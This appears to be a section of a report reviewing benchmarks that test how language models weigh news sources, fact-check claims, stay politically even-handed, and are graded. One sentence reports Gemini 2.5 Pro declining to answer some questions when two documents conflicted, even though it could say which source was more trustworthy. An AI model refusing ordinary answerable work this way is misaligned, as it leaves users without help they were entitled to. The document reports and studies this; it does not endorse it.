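The closest existing test is *Learn2Discern*, the benchmark behind the finding by Ashkinaze and colleagues that models hardly favour reliable news sites. Its 4,248 questions all have numerical answers. The researchers multiply the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3 and attribute the result to one of 132 news sites. Two of the scores are rank correlations with the size of the model's change:

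> source discernment = correlation of |new answer − old answer| with the site's reliability
>
> truth discernment = correlation of |new answer − old answer| with (old answer's error − claim's error)

A third score, correct defence, is the share of right answers that a model keeps when it is given a wrong one. GPT-5 did best on truth discernment (0.22) and correct defence (92%), but its source discernment was only 0.03. Correct defence has the same flaw as counting rejected figures, since a model that never changed its answers would score 100%. The results from different prompts are another reason to use more than one score. Telling models to combine their own answer with the new evidence in a Bayesian way improved source discernment, but they then changed their answers too readily and gave up more correct ones.

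The most useful part of the study separates two reasons for low source discernment. A model may misjudge which sites are reliable, or it may judge them correctly and then not use that judgement. The researchers asked models to rate each site before answering. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with an established reliability score, so they were only moderately accurate. They had a correlation of 0.46 with how far the models' answers moved, so the answers only partly reflected the ratings. Better information about sources would help with misjudgement, but it would do little for a model that doesn't use the judgements it already makes.

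Ashkinaze and colleagues compare the 0.46 with a ceiling of 1, which is too strict. Even a perfectly rational model would fall short of 1, because it would barely move when a trusted site repeated the model's own answer. The low source discernment is also partly a product of the design. In about 37% of trials the model's first answer was already right, and a model that was certain of that answer should have kept it whichever site made the false claim. But the design doesn't fully explain the low discernment, because when the researchers compared only trials with the same question and the same size of error, models moved more for the more reliable site just 51% to 52% of the time.

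*Learn2Discern* controls for memorisation better than most tests because many of its questions are obscure, such as what percentage of Americans saw God as a judge in 1973. But it leaves out the features that matter most for policy figures. Its news sites gain nothing if the model believes them and give no method for the model to examine, and the test doesn't check whether the model names them in its answer.

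*The SMeL Test* (2025), a smaller test, found the same gap between recognising a more trustworthy source and relying on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer some questions when two documents disagreed, even though, when asked to explain, it said the Reuters document was more trustworthy than the one from an unknown source.

### Fact-checking benchmarks

Fact-checking tests use real claims, and the better ones let a system answer that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) sorts 4,568 claims that 50 organisations had checked into four groups: supported, refuted, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

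"Not enough evidence" is for claims that the available evidence neither supports nor refutes. Many fact-checkers call a claim false when nobody has produced support for it, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues told their annotators to label such a claim "not enough evidence" unless there was evidence that the claim was unlikely. A model needs this distinction for the FBI's untraceable counterfeiting figure, which has no support but which no one has shown to be wrong. "Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are true but misleading, such as that a politician has never lost an election when she has only run unopposed.

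However, these two labels apply to only about one in eight of the test claims. Another 62% are refuted, because journalists mostly choose false claims to check, so a system that always answered "refuted" would be right 62% of the time. But its macro F1 score would be low. F1 combines how many of the claims with a given label a system finds and how often it is right when it uses that label. Macro F1 is the average of this score over the four labels. The system would get 0.77 for "refuted" and zero for the other three labels, an average of 0.19, which is slightly worse than the 0.23 for random guessing in a later study.

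*AVeriTeC* also excludes unverifiable statements about the future, so a forecast like CCIA's $600 billion would not qualify. Annotators removed phrases such as "says" from the claims, except where the question was whether someone had really said it. The dataset stores the speaker's name separately, but the scoring doesn't test whether a system takes that person's interests into account.

In the later study, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ran fact-checking systems on *AVeriTeC* and three sets of scientific and climate claims in August 2026. The rankings depended heavily on the data and on which score was used. SANCTUARY had a macro F1 of 0.70 on biomedical claims but 0.31 on climate claims from social media, where a program that used only the words in the claim scored 0.59. On *AVeriTeC*, SANCTUARY gave the right verdict 71% of the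 time, compared with 61% for AIC CTU. But the official score gives credit for a verdict only if the system also found suitable evidence, and on that score AIC CTU got 0.54 and SANCTUARY 0.22.

No system reliably recognised conflicting evidence, and none had an F1 score above 0.22 for it on either of the two datasets that use the label. The label may be part of the reason, because it covers both cases where sources disagree and cases where a speaker leaves things out. A test for policy figures should separate the two, because each calls for a different answer to the user.

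Usmanova and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 a sample of 63 *AVeriTeC* claims under three conditions:

| What the model saw | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 81% |
| The claim and the results of a simple keyword search | 38% |
| The claim and the evidence that annotators had chosen | 87% |

The researchers conclude that finding good evidence is the main obstacle. The 81% also suggests that the test may overstate the model's judgement. The claims date from 2021 or earlier, so the model may have memorised the fact-checks or may recognise the style of a false claim. The 38% is also hard to interpret, because the model may have lost marks for correctly answering "not enough evidence" when the search returned irrelevant pages.

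Uncertain answers are hard to score. DeVerna and colleagues treated PolitiFact's verdicts as the truth and left "not enough information" answers out of their main accuracy score because PolitiFact has no matching category. When a figure can't be verified, "not enough information" is often the most important answer to score.

### The companies' tests of even-handedness

AI companies have published tests of political fairness, which resemble a speaker swap. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing from opposing political positions, such as an essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and well argued, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. On the first measure, the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for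 Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The comparison with GPT-5 is not quite fair, because the Claude models ran with a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed and GPT-5 ran without one.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political angles ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, two of which are close to the behaviour at issue. "Asymmetric coverage" means emphasising one legitimate perspective and neglecting others, and "personal political expression" means presenting a political view as the model's own instead of attributing it to someone. Both were among the most common faults, so OpenAI may partly be measuring lost attribution. But the test excludes web search and the choice of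 sources, which is how a chatbot would come across most policy figures.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of them were about politics, the rate of bias among those could be as high as 1%.

Both tests have had successors. Anthropic still includes a section on political even-handedness in the system cards it publishes with new models, next to one on election integrity. The Center for AI Safety's test, by Phan and colleagues, gives current models much lower scores. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for balance, Gemini 3.1 Pro 41% and Grok 4.3 25%. Anthropic's test covered different models, but the gap is so large that much of it probably comes from differences in what the tests count as bias.

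None of these tests measures how well a model scrutinises numbers. Anthropic's prompts include requests to evaluate the evidence for a position, and Phan and colleagues' list of faults includes asymmetric skepticism, but no prompt includes a figure whose quality the tester knows. A model that accepted a bad number from each side could pass them all. Such figures would be simple to add. One prompt could contain a sound estimate from an industry group and an unsound one from campaigners, and its pair could swap the sources. To pass, a model would have to give more weight to the sound estimate both times.

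### Who grades the answers

Companies mostly use AI models to grade the thousands of answers involved, because the models are fast and consistent. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on the even-handedness of 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But high agreement can arise by chance. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

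Graders can also agree because they share a fault. If models tend to trust impossible statistics that come with a good description of the method, a model grader may reward an answer that accepts them. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a different error, in which GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers although one had not engaged with the request. The three model judges in Park and colleagues' study differed greatly in how strictly they judged attribution.

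Answers are easier to grade when the tester already knows which figures are sound, because the grader then only has to report how much trust the answer expresses in each figure and whether it names the party that gave it. People can quickly check a sample of these reports.

Human graders bring their own politics and prejudices. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite research in which journalists rated claims from men as more credible than claims from women. A grader who dislikes lobbyists may think that "a pro-business think tank claimed, without evidence" is simply accurate. Testers can recruit graders from both political sides and publish their scores separately, or replace the organisations' names with "Group A" and "Group B" before grading. Hiding the names works when graders are judging whether an answer criticises a figure fairly, but not when they are judging whether it describes the group's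 stake properly.

Graders of either kind may also demand equal treatment where the evidence is unequal. In the dispute over the EU's AI Act, a good answer would criticise the €31 billion estimate more than the €3 billion one, because its main assumption is harder to defend. A grader looking for equal depth and equally strong evidence would mark that answer down. The fair comparison is with the difference that the evidence justifies:

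> scrutiny error = |(trust in A − trust in B) − (justified trust in A − justified trust in B)|

If one side's figure deserves 70% trust and the other's 30%, a model that gives both 50% looks balanced but has an error of 40 points. The swap gap still has to be zero, because the claims, stakes and records in that comparison are equal.

Before using any grader, a tester can give it a mix of good answers and answers with known faults, such as an unattributed figure or an impossible confidence interval. The tester can then swap the organisations' names in those answers and have the grader score them again. A grader would fail this check if it penalised a missing assumption more when the omission helped industry than when it helped campaigners, however often it agreed with other graders.
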